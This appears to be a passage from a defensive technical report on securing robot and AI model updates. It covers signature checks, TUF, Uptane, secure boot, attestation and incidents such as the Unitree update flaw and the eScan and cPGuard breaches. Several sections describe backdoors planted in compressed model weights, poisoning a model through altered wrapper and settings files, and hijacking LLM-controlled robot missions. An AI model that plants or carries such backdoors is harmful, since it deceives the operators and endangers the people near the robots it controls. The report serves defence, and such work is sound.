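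Some developers now sign their original weights, but the signature covers the hash of that file, and a compressed copy has a different hash. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, so no signature connects it to the original. Whoever compressed the weights could sign the copy, but they could also sign one with a backdoor. The only way to prove that a copy is faithful is to repeat the compression and get the same hash. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model sign a list of the inputs (the original weights, the settings, the calibration data and the build environment) so that anyone can repeat the compression.

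A looser check, which accepts small differences as normal rounding, gives much less protection. In their tests, random changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding differences, and a targeted edit also passed the check. In a model the size of OpenVLA, 0.2% is 14 million weights, while the backdoor in *FlipVLA* needed changes to at most 68.

Exact rebuilding does not protect against malicious original weights. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly once compressed. Compressing them correctly then produces the harmful file, and every rebuild matches it. A robot maker therefore has to run its acceptance tests on the compressed copy that the robot will use, even if it has already tested the original.

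## How a device decides whether to accept an update

A release may reach the robot through servers and networks that the maker does not control. The robot's update service can check the release only against what the robot already holds: its version number, its model name, its clock and the public keys the maker installed at the factory.

### The check, step by step

Suppose the wheeled robot runs version 41 and the maker releases version 42, an 800-megabyte file. The maker also signs a short description of the file, called a manifest or metadata. It gives the version number, the robot model, the file's size and hash, and an expiry date. A sound update service then works in this order:

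1. Fetch the description. The robot stops downloading at a set size, because a hostile server could otherwise send data until the robot's storage is full.
2. Verify the signature, using a public key already in the robot. If this fails, the robot discards the description, since an attacker could have written any part of it.
3. Check the version. The new number must be higher than 41. Without this rule an attacker could send version 38, which carries a genuine signature but has a known flaw. This is a downgrade attack.
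4. Check the age. An attacker who can't forge a signature can still keep resending last year's description, so that the robot never learns of a newer release. This is a freeze attack, and it works only until the description expires.
5. Check the model. A genuine update for a robot with different motors could be as dangerous as a forged one.
6. Download the file, up to the stated size, and compare its hash with the one in the description.
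7. Install the same copy that passed the hash check. If the update service checks one copy and installs another, someone with access to the storage can swap the file in between.

If any step fails, the robot keeps version 41 and reports the failure. Under The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure updates, a failed attempt should also never leave a device unable to update later.

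The maker signs only the description, which contains the file's hash. This protects the whole file, because an altered file no longer matches that hash, and altering the hash invalidates the signature. The robot can also check the description first and, if it fails, reject the update before downloading 800 megabytes.

The age check depends on the robot's clock. If the clock runs a year fast, every description looks expired and the robot refuses all updates. If it runs a year slow, expired descriptions can still pass, so an attacker can replay them. The deployment guide for Uptane, the car industry's update framework, therefore calls for a secure source of time and advises against GPS, because attackers can easily fake civilian GPS signals. Control units that follow Uptane also refuse a time earlier than one they have already verified. A robot stored for a year with a flat battery needs a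 trustworthy time before its first check.

Developers sometimes leave out a check that a device should make before accepting an update. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which other researchers attacked a reference version of Uptane on test hardware. The defences held against the modelled attacks, but freeze attacks and others became possible when the software omitted checks such as the one on expiry dates. A normal update installs correctly with or without the expiry check, so ordinary testing would not reveal the omission.

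### Unitree: a robot that could not recognise its maker

Unitree's update packages failed at step 2. The company encrypts the packages, and its robots derive the decryption key partly from secret values built into their update software. A robot accepts any package that has the right format and decrypts properly. Anyone can extract the secret values from one robot, so AHA! concludes that a robot can't distinguish Unitree's packages from those made by an attacker or a hobbyist.

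Andreas Makris found the flaw, and AHA! published it in late February 2026 as CVE-2026-1442, its identifier in a public catalog of security flaws. It appeared to affect every robot Unitree was then selling. An altered package could overwrite the robot's entire operating system, permanently ruining the robot or installing a backdoor that survives later updates. AHA! estimated the severity at 7.8 out of 10.

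The estimate takes into account that an attacker needs local access and some action by a user. When AHA! published, no method was publicly known for installing an altered package without the owner's knowledge, so the flaw was mainly useful to people who could already handle the robot, such as its owner, a repair shop or a second-hand seller. The flaw would threaten the whole fleet if someone also took control of update delivery, for example by breaking into Unitree's update servers. The Bluetooth flaws in Unitree robots are a separate problem because they give access without an update package.

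AHA! did not contact Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. The US government's vulnerability database last changed its entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), on 11 March 2026. The entry links only to AHA!'s material and lists no fix or notice from Unitree, though the company could have released a fix later or without announcing it.

AHA! suggests replacing the shared secret with signatures. Unitree could do this with one last package in the old format that installs a public key and a signature check. Robots that received it would then refuse unsigned packages, but robots that missed it would remain vulnerable. The repair would also be unreliable on a robot that someone had already altered, because the altered software could report success without installing anything.

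### The Update Framework: four roles with separate keys

A signature check makes the signing key the most valuable thing to steal. If the maker keeps the key on the server that publishes updates, anyone who breaks into the server can sign software. Keeping the key in a safe means someone has to fetch it for every signature, which makes it impractical to sign a new description with a short expiry date each day.

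TUF deals with this by dividing the signing among four roles with separate keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux. Each role signs its own list:

- Root signs the list of public keys for every role and the number of signatures each role needs. The maker keeps the root keys offline, away from any networked computer, and puts a first copy of the list in the robot at the factory.
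- Targets signs the list of update files with their sizes and hashes. It can also delegate part of the job, for example by letting a motor supplier sign motor firmware and nothing else.
- Snapshot signs the list of current version numbers for all the targets lists. Without it, an attacker could combine this month's control programs with last year's motor firmware, both genuine. Unitree's warning that a Go1 can't stand up with new programs on early firmware shows what such a mixture can do.
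- Timestamp signs a very short statement that contains the hash of the current snapshot list. An automatic process signs it again at frequent intervals with a new, short expiry date, so its key has to be online.

The robot checks the root list first, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets lists, and finally the update file. Usually nothing has changed and the robot can stop after the timestamp list, so frequent checks use few resources. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as one reason to keep the timestamp and snapshot lists separate. Another is that separating them allows the snapshot key to stay offline.

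If a thief steals a targets, snapshot or timestamp key, the holders of the root keys sign a new list of trusted keys without it. Replacing the root keys takes signatures from both the old and the new keys. If the first root list requires two signatures and the second requires three, the second list needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. A robot that has been in storage for years downloads and checks each newer root list in turn until it reaches the current keys.

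TUF also protects against fast-forward attacks, in which a thief with the online keys signs lists with an enormous version number, such as one billion. When the maker recovers and publishes list 43, the robots would reject it as a downgrade. To prevent this, a robot deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot lists whenever the root list replaces the keys for either role, so that it accepts the lower number.

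TUF cannot stop someone who controls the robot's network connection from blocking updates, and the robot will notice only when a list expires. TUF leaves the response to the maker. A robot that ignores the expiry may run flawed software for months, but if it stops working instead, an attacker can disable it by cutting its connection. According to the specification, safe recovery is nearly impossible if thieves get enough root keys, and the affected devices should be assumed to contain malware.

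The next table adapts an analysis Python's developers made for PyPI. It assumes that the thief has as many keys as each role requires and can control what the device downloads.

| Stolen keys | Install malicious software | Hold devices on an old version | Mix versions never released together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until another list expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
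| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Yes, until another list expires | Yes, until another list expires |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A stolen targets key is harmless by itself because the thief also needs a snapshot list that includes the false targets list and a timestamp statement that matches the snapshot.

Separate signing keys protect devices only if the maker keeps them in different places. *PEP 458*, a simpler design for Python's package registry, keeps the timestamp key, the snapshot key and the key that signs individual packages online, and allows one key to do all three jobs. This lets volunteers' uploads go live at once, but anyone who breaks into the server that holds the key can then serve malicious packages. A robot maker that releases one update a month has much less reason to accept this risk, because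 it can keep the key that signs its updates offline between releases.

PEP 458 also notes a limit of hardware security modules, devices that sign files without revealing the key. They stop an intruder from stealing the key, but not from signing files with it during the break-in.

### How many signatures to require

Any TUF role can require signatures from several keys, and the number required is called the threshold. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any particular key in a given year, and each theft is independent of the others. If the role has only one key, the thief has a 5% chance of being able to forge updates that year. If two of three keys must sign, the thief needs at least two. The chance of stealing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.71%, and the chance of stealing all three is 0.05³ = 0.01%, so the total is about 0.7%.

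Requiring every key would protect better against theft, but the maker could not sign updates if it lost even one key, which can happen when hardware breaks or staff leave. The table assumes that each key has a separate 5% chance of being lost each year.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the maker can't sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
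| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring signatures from two of three keys protects much better against both theft and loss of a key than relying on a single key. Requiring three of five is safer still, but it takes five reliable people to hold the keys.

The advantage of requiring two of three keys instead of a single key depends on noticing thefts. If the maker replaces stolen keys every year, the chance of a forged update over ten years is 40% with one key and 7% with two of three. If nobody notices the thefts and the keys never change, each key has a 40% chance of being stolen within ten years, and the chance that thieves hold at least two of the three is 35%, almost as high as with one key. A maker should therefore replace keys on a schedule, even without signs of theft.

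The independence of the keys matters just as much. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that exposes all three keys, such as a flaw in the brand of hardware token all three signers use. The yearly risk then rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. If the three keys are files on the same server, a single break-in exposes them all and the risk returns to 5%. Different people should therefore hold the keys, in different places and preferably on different equipment.

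Requiring several signatures does not protect against a compromised build system if the signers approve whatever it produces. In the SolarWinds attack, three people with separate keys could all have signed the backdoored file in good faith. Each signature adds more protection if the signer first rebuilds the release on a separate machine and compares hashes.

### Uptane: two repositories for one vehicle

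Modern cars can contain more than 100 small computers, called electronic control units, and two cars of the same model may need different software. Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that under earlier systems, carmakers could either tailor updates to each vehicle on demand, which requires an online key, or use offline keys and withstand a break-in at the server, but not both.

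Uptane gives its image and director repositories separate keys, each with its own set of TUF roles. The image repository uses offline keys to sign a list of every available update for every control unit in every vehicle. The director repository uses online keys to sign a list for one vehicle at a time. An update begins when the car sends the director a signed report of what its control units are running. The director checks the report, looks up which versions work together, and signs the list for that car. The car's main update computer then compares the director's list with the image repository's before accepting a file.

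This comparison is called full verification. Some control units are too slow or have too little memory for it, so Uptane also allows partial verification, in which a unit checks only the director's targets list. Relying on that single signature brings back some of the risk of having one key. An attacker who has stolen the director's targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network could make such a unit install malicious software. A unit that verifies fully would refuse it, because the file would not be on the image repository's list. A unit that verifies partially also has no truly secure way to stop trusting a stolen key, because it doesn't process the root list.

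A robot could use the same division. Its main computer has ample power for full verification, while a small motor controller might manage only partial verification. The motor controller would then rely on the main computer to keep attackers off the robot's internal wiring. An earlier version of the Uptane standard barred over-the-air updates for units that can't do even partial verification, so those units would have to be updated in a workshop.

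Uptane permits secret keys shared between a control unit and a server for some purposes, such as signing the unit's reports, because they need less computing power. Each unit should have its own key, unlike Unitree's robots, which have secrets in common. But a break-in at the server that stores the keys could still force the maker to replace them in every vehicle. Uptane's guide therefore recommends a separate, isolated key server that can only check reports and encrypt files for particular units, and never releases a key. Public-key pairs avoid this risk because the director needs only the public half.

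Hagen and colleagues also summarise a 2024 study by Lorch and others that used automated reasoning to search Uptane's design for weaknesses. It found all five already known and six new ones, and the body that maintains the standard acknowledged all six. Uptane had been in development for years by then, so a robot maker that designs its own update protocol without such scrutiny has probably missed weaknesses too.

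### SUIT: a common format for small devices

Small devices often have room for only one signed description of an update and a little code to read it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is working on a common format called SUIT, short for Software Updates for Internet of Things. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a manifest that lists where to find new firmware and which devices it is for, and contains cryptographic information that protects the manifest. The format is binary, which keeps it compact.

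A common manifest format would let a robot maker use the same checking code in a camera from one supplier and a motor controller from another, instead of trusting each supplier's own scheme. But if the maker signs manifests with a single key on its update server, anyone who steals that key can still make a false manifest that every device accepts.

The June 2026 draft is the 37th revision and has 102 pages. In July 2026, IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* still listed it and a companion draft on encrypting firmware as blocked in the queue for final publication. The companion draft treats secrecy as an addition to the manifest, whereas Unitree relied on encryption to prove where a package came from.

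### eScan and cPGuard: break-ins at the delivery step

In two attacks in 2026, intruders reached the servers that deliver updates for security software. Like a robot's update service, this software runs with extensive rights and installs new versions automatically.

On 20 January 2026, attackers gained access to the configuration of a regional update server for eScan, an antivirus program made by the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. For about two hours, the server sent customers a malicious file in place of a genuine eScan program. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Kaspersky found infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mainly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines.

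Two security companies give conflicting accounts of the signature. Kaspersky says that the malicious program, Reload.exe, had a fake and invalid signature. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Morphisec says the attackers signed their packages with a compromised eScan certificate. A certificate links a public key to a company's name, so an attacker who can use the matching private key can sign as that company. Kaspersky and Morphisec may have examined different files, since Kaspersky describes one program and Morphisec describes the packages in general.

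What would have stopped the attack depends on whether the signature was valid. If it was invalid, eScan's updater either did not check it or ignored the result, and step 2 of a correct check would have rejected the file. If it was valid, step 2 would have accepted the file, and the company needed a threshold or separate roles so that one stolen key was not enough. A maker that used TUF, with offline keys for its targets list, would have been protected in both cases unless the attackers had stolen those keys too.

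The malware also changed a system file to block the computer from reaching eScan's update servers, and it set the date of the last update to the current day so that the program seemed to be working. MicroWorld isolated the affected servers and prepared a repair, but infected machines couldn't fetch it automatically. Morphisec said its customers had to contact MicroWorld to get it. For robots, the equivalent would be a technician visiting every affected machine.

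The attack on cPGuard, a security program for web servers made by OPSShield, was faster. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) reports that an attacker uploaded eight fake versions to the company's update storage between 02:04 and 02:09 UTC on 2 November 2026. Over about the next 70 minutes, roughly 2,950 customer servers installed a fake version and ran it with full administrator rights. It collected passwords and login keys and left a hidden way for the attacker to get back in.

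The attacker had obtained the key for uploading to the storage, and OPSShield does not yet know how. An upload key should only let its holder deliver files. If each server had required a signature from a key kept elsewhere, the fake versions could not have run. It is unclear from Help Net Security's account whether cPGuard checked signatures. OPSShield lists many credentials that it says it has revoked or replaced, including storage, cloud, login and licence keys, but no key for signing updates. This suggests, but does not prove, that there was no signature check.

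The attacker prepared by ordering a free trial and studying how the program communicated with OPSShield's licensing system. The first probe came about ten hours before the fake update. Anyone can study a robot the same way by buying one, so its update check has to be secure even against someone who knows exactly how it works.

OPSShield numbered its repaired version 5.88.26, above the fakes, which ran from 5.88.12 to 5.88.19. If the attacker had chosen the highest number the software could handle, a simple rule that accepts only higher numbers would have blocked the repair. TUF addresses this fast-forward problem.

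### What a signature covers in an AI release

An AI model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, often in several files, along with settings and templates (standard texts that the program fills in with each request). Other programs, called wrappers, prepare the model's input and process its output. A signature on the weights alone does not verify the settings, templates or wrappers.

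The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for signing AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing. The publisher hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, and that Red Hat distributes a tool that can verify such signatures before a server starts using a model. But verification is still a manual step on the usual download path. A typical server fetches a model from an address whose contents can change and runs it without checking it against anything.

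One reason for skipping the check is that hashing very large files takes time. Kliukovkin found that a separate hashing pass after the download added up to 53% to delivery time, while hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. At that speed, a model the size of OpenVLA would take one to two minutes, depending on how many bits each weight uses. That delay is a burden for a data centre that starts new copies all day, but trivial for a robot that installs new weights once a month.

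Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking a model before every use, because insiders can alter it after it arrives. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. Their system hashes the weights on the graphics processor as they load, up to 269 times faster than on an ordinary processor. A robot could run such a check each time it starts, along with the checks on its other software.

In August 2026, Arif, Lou and Zheng showed in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* how someone can change a system's behaviour without altering signed weights. In their scenario, a malicious developer republishes a genuine model with an altered wrapper and settings file. The wrapper changes the model's answers only if it contains a hidden marker and the settings file contains matching values. Someone who inspects either file alone sees little that looks suspicious.

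The researchers tested 15 language and image models. For the five they studied most closely, the change appeared in the final output 91% to 100% of the time. With a signature check that covered the weights but not the wrapper and settings, it still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. The check did not cover the altered files, and the paper attributes such variation to how each test displayed and processed the answers. With scanners that searched the settings or wrapper for suspicious content, the change still appeared in 71% to 80% of cases. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, because any edit to the wrapper or settings then invalidates the signature.

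The changes were deliberately harmless, such as an added banner or disclaimer, and some kinds rarely worked. Reordering cited sources succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, mostly because few answers contained a list of sources. None of the tests involved a robot, but the weakness would carry over because a robot's program also processes the model's output before acting on it. For example, a model might output movements on a scale from −1 to 1, with a settings file defining 1 as 5 centimetres. Changing the 5 to 10 would double every movement of the arm, and the weights would still match their signature.

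For a robot, the signed list therefore has to include the weights in the compressed form that the robot runs, the settings, the templates and the program that turns the model's output into movement. The update service also has to refuse files that are missing from the list, or an attacker could add a new settings file instead of editing the old one. It also has to check who signed the list. The malicious developer in Arif and colleagues' scenario could sign the whole altered bundle with their own key, and a robot that accepts any valid signature would install it. Accepting only the keys that the robot's maker installed prevents this.

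## What runs when the device starts, and the limits an update cannot lift

An update service checks a file's signature once, before installing it. If someone replaces the installed file later, for example by writing to the storage chip through a cable, the update service does not check the replacement. Secure boot covers this case by checking the signature every time the device starts.

### The chain from the chip to the operating system

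The check has to begin with something nobody can alter. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how this works on Jetson, a family of small computers common in robots:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program that the factory built permanently into the chip.
2. This program checks the public key supplied with the next program against a hash stored in fuses, which are tiny switches that the robot maker can set once and never reset.
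3. If the key matches, the program uses it to check the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system's files against a second set of keys, under a scheme that the maker has to enable separately.

If any check fails, the device does not run the next program. Control programs, settings and model weights load after step 4, so these steps don't check them. A maker who wants them checked at each start has to add that check. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that an attacker may be able to change the weights after the main processor checks them and before the graphics processor uses them. Like Gan and Ghodsi, they propose hashing on the graphics processor.

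Secure boot protects a robot only if the maker creates the keys, sets the fuses and installs signed software. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* found that secure boot was not enforced on the main board of Unitree's Go2, and concluded that an owner cannot verify what software the robot is running. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists a similar flaw from 2020 in a robot from the Teradyne group, where unprotected start-up settings let a user boot a different operating system.

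Fuses also make mistakes permanent. If a chip accepts only one key and a thief steals it, the maker cannot replace it in robots already sold. NVIDIA's newer Jetson Thor accepts 16 keys, and the maker can revoke the first 15. But any of the 16 can sign a bootloader, so each extra key increases the risk of theft. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one that year would be 56%. A maker should keep the spare keys offline and apart from the one in use.

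The permanent program in step 1 has the same drawback. Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, reports a flaw in this program on two generations of iPhone chips. Apple cannot fix the flaw with an update, though an attacker needs physical access to the phone to exploit it. Physical access can also help an attacker get past code that has no flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a precisely timed disturbance of the power supply can make a signature check pass when it should fail, unless the chip is protected against this.

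### Where the device keeps its keys

A public key needs protection only from replacement, but a device also holds secret keys, such as those it uses to sign reports about itself. If these are in ordinary storage, anyone who breaks into the main processor can copy them. Many car chips therefore include a hardware security module, usually a small separate processor with its own memory. Medam and Bruce (2026) explain in *Automotive HSMs* that the main processor can send the module only a fixed set of commands, such as "verify this signature". The module returns the result without revealing the key.

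The module can also restrict what each key is used for. For example, it can limit a key to checking start-up software. Cheaper versions run on the main processor and rely on its memory protection, which gives weaker separation.

The main limit is space. These modules have a small number of fixed key slots, and a car may stay on the road for 10 to 20 years. In that time makers may have to switch to signatures that withstand quantum computers. A public key for a common current method takes 64 bytes, while the smallest for ML-DSA, a standard quantum-resistant method, takes 1,312, so a slot built for the first cannot hold the second. Larger signatures also take longer to check, which matters for a brake controller that has to be ready soon after the driver turns the key.

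Medam and Bruce also note that an attacker with laboratory equipment may infer a key from the module's power use, and that a bug in the module's firmware undermines everything that relies on it. Many carmakers use the modules only for secure boot and basic key storage, so other cryptographic work still happens on the less protected main processor.

### The version counter and the way back

If someone writes an old version, such as version 38, directly to a robot's storage, secure boot will accept it because the maker's signature is genuine. The update service's version check doesn't help, since writing directly to storage bypasses it. To block this downgrade attack, the chip needs a version counter, a protected number that gives the oldest version allowed to start and can only go up.

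Fuses suit this job because they can't be reset. Each increase in the counter sets one more fuse, so 32 fuses allow 32 increases. A robot that gets monthly updates for 15 years receives 180 releases, so the maker has to save the increases for releases that fix a serious flaw.

The counter makes reversal, the deliberate return to an earlier version after a bad update, much harder. Suppose version 42 fixes a serious security flaw and raises the counter, but also makes the robot stumble on ramps. The robot would walk properly on version 41, but the chip will no longer start that version. The maker has to write version 43, which combines the old walking program with the security fix, and until it is ready the robots must either keep running version 42 or stand idle.

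In January 2026, some OnePlus phones would no longer start after their owners tried to return to older firmware. According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), new firmware had introduced a hardware version counter. OnePlus said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next regular update.

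Raising the counter can also leave a device without a working backup. Google's Pixel phones keep two copies of their system, so that if one fails to start, the phone can use the other. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* warns that after the May 2026 update, the second copy on affected phones still contains an older bootloader, which the phone rejects because the counter has been raised. If the owner then installs a build that fails, the phone falls back to the second copy and cannot start. Google advises installing the full update a second time so that both copies are new enough. It gave the same warning for the May 2025 update.

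A robot maker can reduce the risk by releasing version 42 first and raising the counter some weeks later, once the new version has proved reliable. Until then, an attacker can still install the flawed version 41. Another option is a list of forbidden versions, which NVIDIA's network cards use, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*. A robot with such a list could return from version 42 to 40 if only 41 had the flaw, whereas a raised counter would block both 40 and 41. But the list must include every flawed version, and the robot must reject older copies of it.

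### What attestation proves

Secure boot protects the device but doesn't show anyone else what software it is running. To find out, a fleet operator needs attestation, in which the device provides a signed statement of its software. During start-up, the device hashes each program before running it and records the hash in protected memory. The operator's server then sends a random number, and the device signs that number together with the recorded hashes, using a key that never leaves its security module. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved release. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't resend an old statement.

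A valid statement proves that the device holding this key recorded these hashes when it last started. It does not prove that the software is safe. Every computer running the backdoored SolarWinds update would have passed, because the backdoor was in the approved release. It also does not cover changes to a program in memory after start-up.

Attestation also covers only the files the device hashes. If the wheeled robot's settings file is not among them, a robot with an obstacle threshold of 0.10 metres will send the same hashes as one with a threshold of 1.0 metre. An owner also learns little from the statement unless the maker publishes the correct hashes for comparison.

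### Sensors and motor controllers

The small controllers inside motors and sensors often have none of these protections. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) describe this uneven protection in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, a study of LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses).

A self-driving vehicle's main computer usually has a hardware root of trust, the fixed code and protected keys that secure boot relies on. But the LiDAR connected to it may not check its own start-up software or updates, and the main computer then uses whatever distances the LiDAR sends.

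A sensor that checks signatures will still run malicious code inserted before the vendor signed the firmware. Signatures also tend to cover only the main firmware and leave out calibration tables and settings, which technicians can often rewrite in the field. If a changed calibration value doubled every distance the wheeled robot measured, an obstacle half a metre away would read as 1.0 metre. The robot's braking threshold would still be correctly set to 1.0 metre, but it would start braking half a metre from the obstacle and hit it at 0.92 metres a second.

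To find out what a compromised sensor could do to a real vehicle, Hallyburton and Pajic put dormant malicious code into the firmware of an Ouster LiDAR. Ouster's engineers helped them do this in a closed test environment, so the experiment does not reveal a flaw in the products Ouster sells. The researchers then activated the code from a distance, without accessing the vehicle's network. The vehicle was a tactical autonomous vehicle running its normal production software.

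In one test the LiDAR stopped sending data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop that looked like an ordinary sensor fault. In another, the LiDAR reported people who weren't there, and the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its route. In the most dangerous test, the LiDAR left out a traffic barrel and the vehicle drove into it. The vehicle's cameras worked normally throughout, but its software evidently gave the LiDAR more weight. The researchers demonstrated each outcome once, under supervision, so the tests show that it can happen but not how reliably.

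Hallyburton and Pajic recommend secure boot and signed firmware inside the sensor, followed by attestation from the sensor to the main computer. Attestation would expose firmware altered after signing but not code inserted earlier, because the approved hash would already cover that code. They therefore also call for supplier vetting and independent firmware audits.

Small controllers can check their own firmware. *Design of the Secure Smart Scooter with Automatic Lane Detection* (2026) describes a scooter whose controller verifies its firmware at every start and before every update. The design relies on a secret key in protected storage, so each scooter should have its own key.

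### Updating small controllers across a fleet

Updating these controllers is often laborious. In the robotics forum post *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, hadiaali describes a fleet of mobile robots with Jetson main computers and separate small controllers for motors and safety. The operator updates the main computers over the air but has to plug a cable into each robot to change a small controller. This is annoying with three robots and takes a full day with thirty, so the operator will be tempted to put off security fixes.

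The main computer could pass signed firmware to the small controllers instead, though the operator found it awkward to recover from a bad file. People who replied advised taking the robot out of service during the update and releasing the main software and controller firmware as one tested pair. Some of them sell fleet management tools, but the advice fits Unitree's warning about mismatched versions on the Go1.

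Remote updates add a security risk that nobody in the thread discusses. An attacker who takes over the main computer can't change the safety controller's firmware as long as the controller accepts updates only through a cable. Once the main computer can deliver those updates, the controller's own signature check is the only protection left.

### Limits outside the update path

An independent limit is a restriction that the updated software cannot change. It may be a separate safety controller with its own sensors and a direct connection to the brakes, or a simple hardware component. For example, a motor's turning force depends on its current, so a circuit that caps the current also caps the force, whatever the software commands. *SoK* (2025), a study of humanoid robot security, describes power cut-outs with fast-acting fuses that disconnect a circuit when the current is too high.

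ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025. Part 1 covers robot manufacturers, and Part 2 covers the companies that install robots in workplaces. According to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the new edition explicitly states functional safety requirements that the old one only implied. Functional safety means that protective functions, such as an emergency stop, keep working despite hardware or software faults. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, written from a manufacturer's point of view, says the standard now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, and that every manufacturer will probably have gaps to fill.

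ANSI, the American standards institute, lists two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements, and a test of the maximum force that robots in the first class can apply. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects safety. IDEC, a supplier of safety equipment, notes that Part 2 has new sections on cybersecurity, remote control and a single point of control. These summaries don't mention a ban on changing safety functions through updates, so a buyer should ask the maker whether an update can change them.

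ISO 10218 also leaves out many of the robots that ordinary people will meet. It covers factory arms, but ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products (such as a humanoid sold for use at home), medical and military robots, and service robots in places open to the public.

An independent limit would have prevented some of the collisions in the stopping-distance example. In the table, the robot normally drives at 1.5 metres a second, and the speed cap is 1.2. The separate safety controller brakes whenever its own sensor detects an obstacle within 0.8 metres, with the same reaction time and braking strength as the main program.

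| Independent limit | Threshold cut to 0.5 m | Threshold cut to 0.10 m | Top speed raised to 2 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Hits at 0.92 m/s | Hits at 1.5 m/s | Hits at 0.89 m/s |
| Speed cap | Stops 0.02 m short | Hits at 1.2 m/s | Stops 0.52 m short |
| Separate braking | Stops 0.09 m short | Stops 0.09 m short | Hits at 0.89 m/s |
| Both | Stops 0.32 m short | Stops 0.32 m short | Stops 0.52 m short |

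Each limit alone leaves one collision, because the speed cap doesn't prevent late braking and the fixed braking distance is too short at 2 metres a second. Together, the limits prevent all three collisions, but the robot always drives 20% slower. The separate controller also needs its own sensor. If it shared a LiDAR with the main program, the attack that hid the traffic barrel would hide it from both.

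Cutting the power is not always safe either. A wheeled robot that loses drive power can brake and stand still, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone. An attacker can also use a safety stop to cause disruption, as in the first LiDAR test.

Limits on speed and force do not stop a robot from spying, because it can spy while standing still. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and two colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that a Unitree G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Sabouri also describes reports of repeated audio capture. A physical microphone switch, or a network that blocks unknown servers, would protect the owner better than these limits.

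A robot can also do harm while moving slowly and gently, for example by delivering the wrong medicine or blocking a fire exit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, uses the term "safety-compliant" mission hijacking for attacks that take over a robot's task without exceeding its physical limits. It recommends signed missions with a narrow scope, alongside an independent safety mechanism. If a hospital robot has signed permission to deliver to any room, an attacker could send medicine to whichever room they chose. Limiting the permission to one ward and a two-hour period would prevent this.

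## Changing a robot's software without passing the update check

Signature checks and secure boot protect the routes a maker built for software updates. A robot has other connections, such as Bluetooth for setting up Wi-Fi, a cloud service for the phone app and a remote login for support staff. If any of them lets a stranger run commands with full rights, the stranger can change the robot's software without sending it an update.

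On Linux, an account called root can write to any file and start or stop any program. Someone who gains root access to the wheeled robot, for example through a flaw in its Wi-Fi set-up, can cut the obstacle threshold in the settings file from 1.0 metre to 0.10 metres. The update service won't detect the change, because it checks only files that arrive as updates, and the robot will still report version 42. On a Jetson computer, the change will also survive a restart, because the standard secure boot checks don't cover settings.

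Perfecting the update check alone gains little if a robot has other routes to root. Suppose it has six routes, including the update path, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. The chance of at least one flaw is 26%, and a perfect update check lowers it only to 23%.

Researchers have taken over Unitree robots in several ways that did not need the altered update packages AHA! warned about. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, public evidence shows only that someone found and demonstrated a flaw. Three of these involved other Unitree flaws, in wireless set-up or user programs. In a sixth case, attackers used a flaw to breach GL.iNet's routers in November 2026.

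### Remote support tunnels: the Unitree Go1

A tunnel is a connection that a device opens to an outside server and keeps open, so that someone elsewhere can reach the device through it. Home routers usually block connections from outside but allow those that a device inside the home starts. A tunnel therefore lets in support staff and anyone who gains control of the tunnel service.

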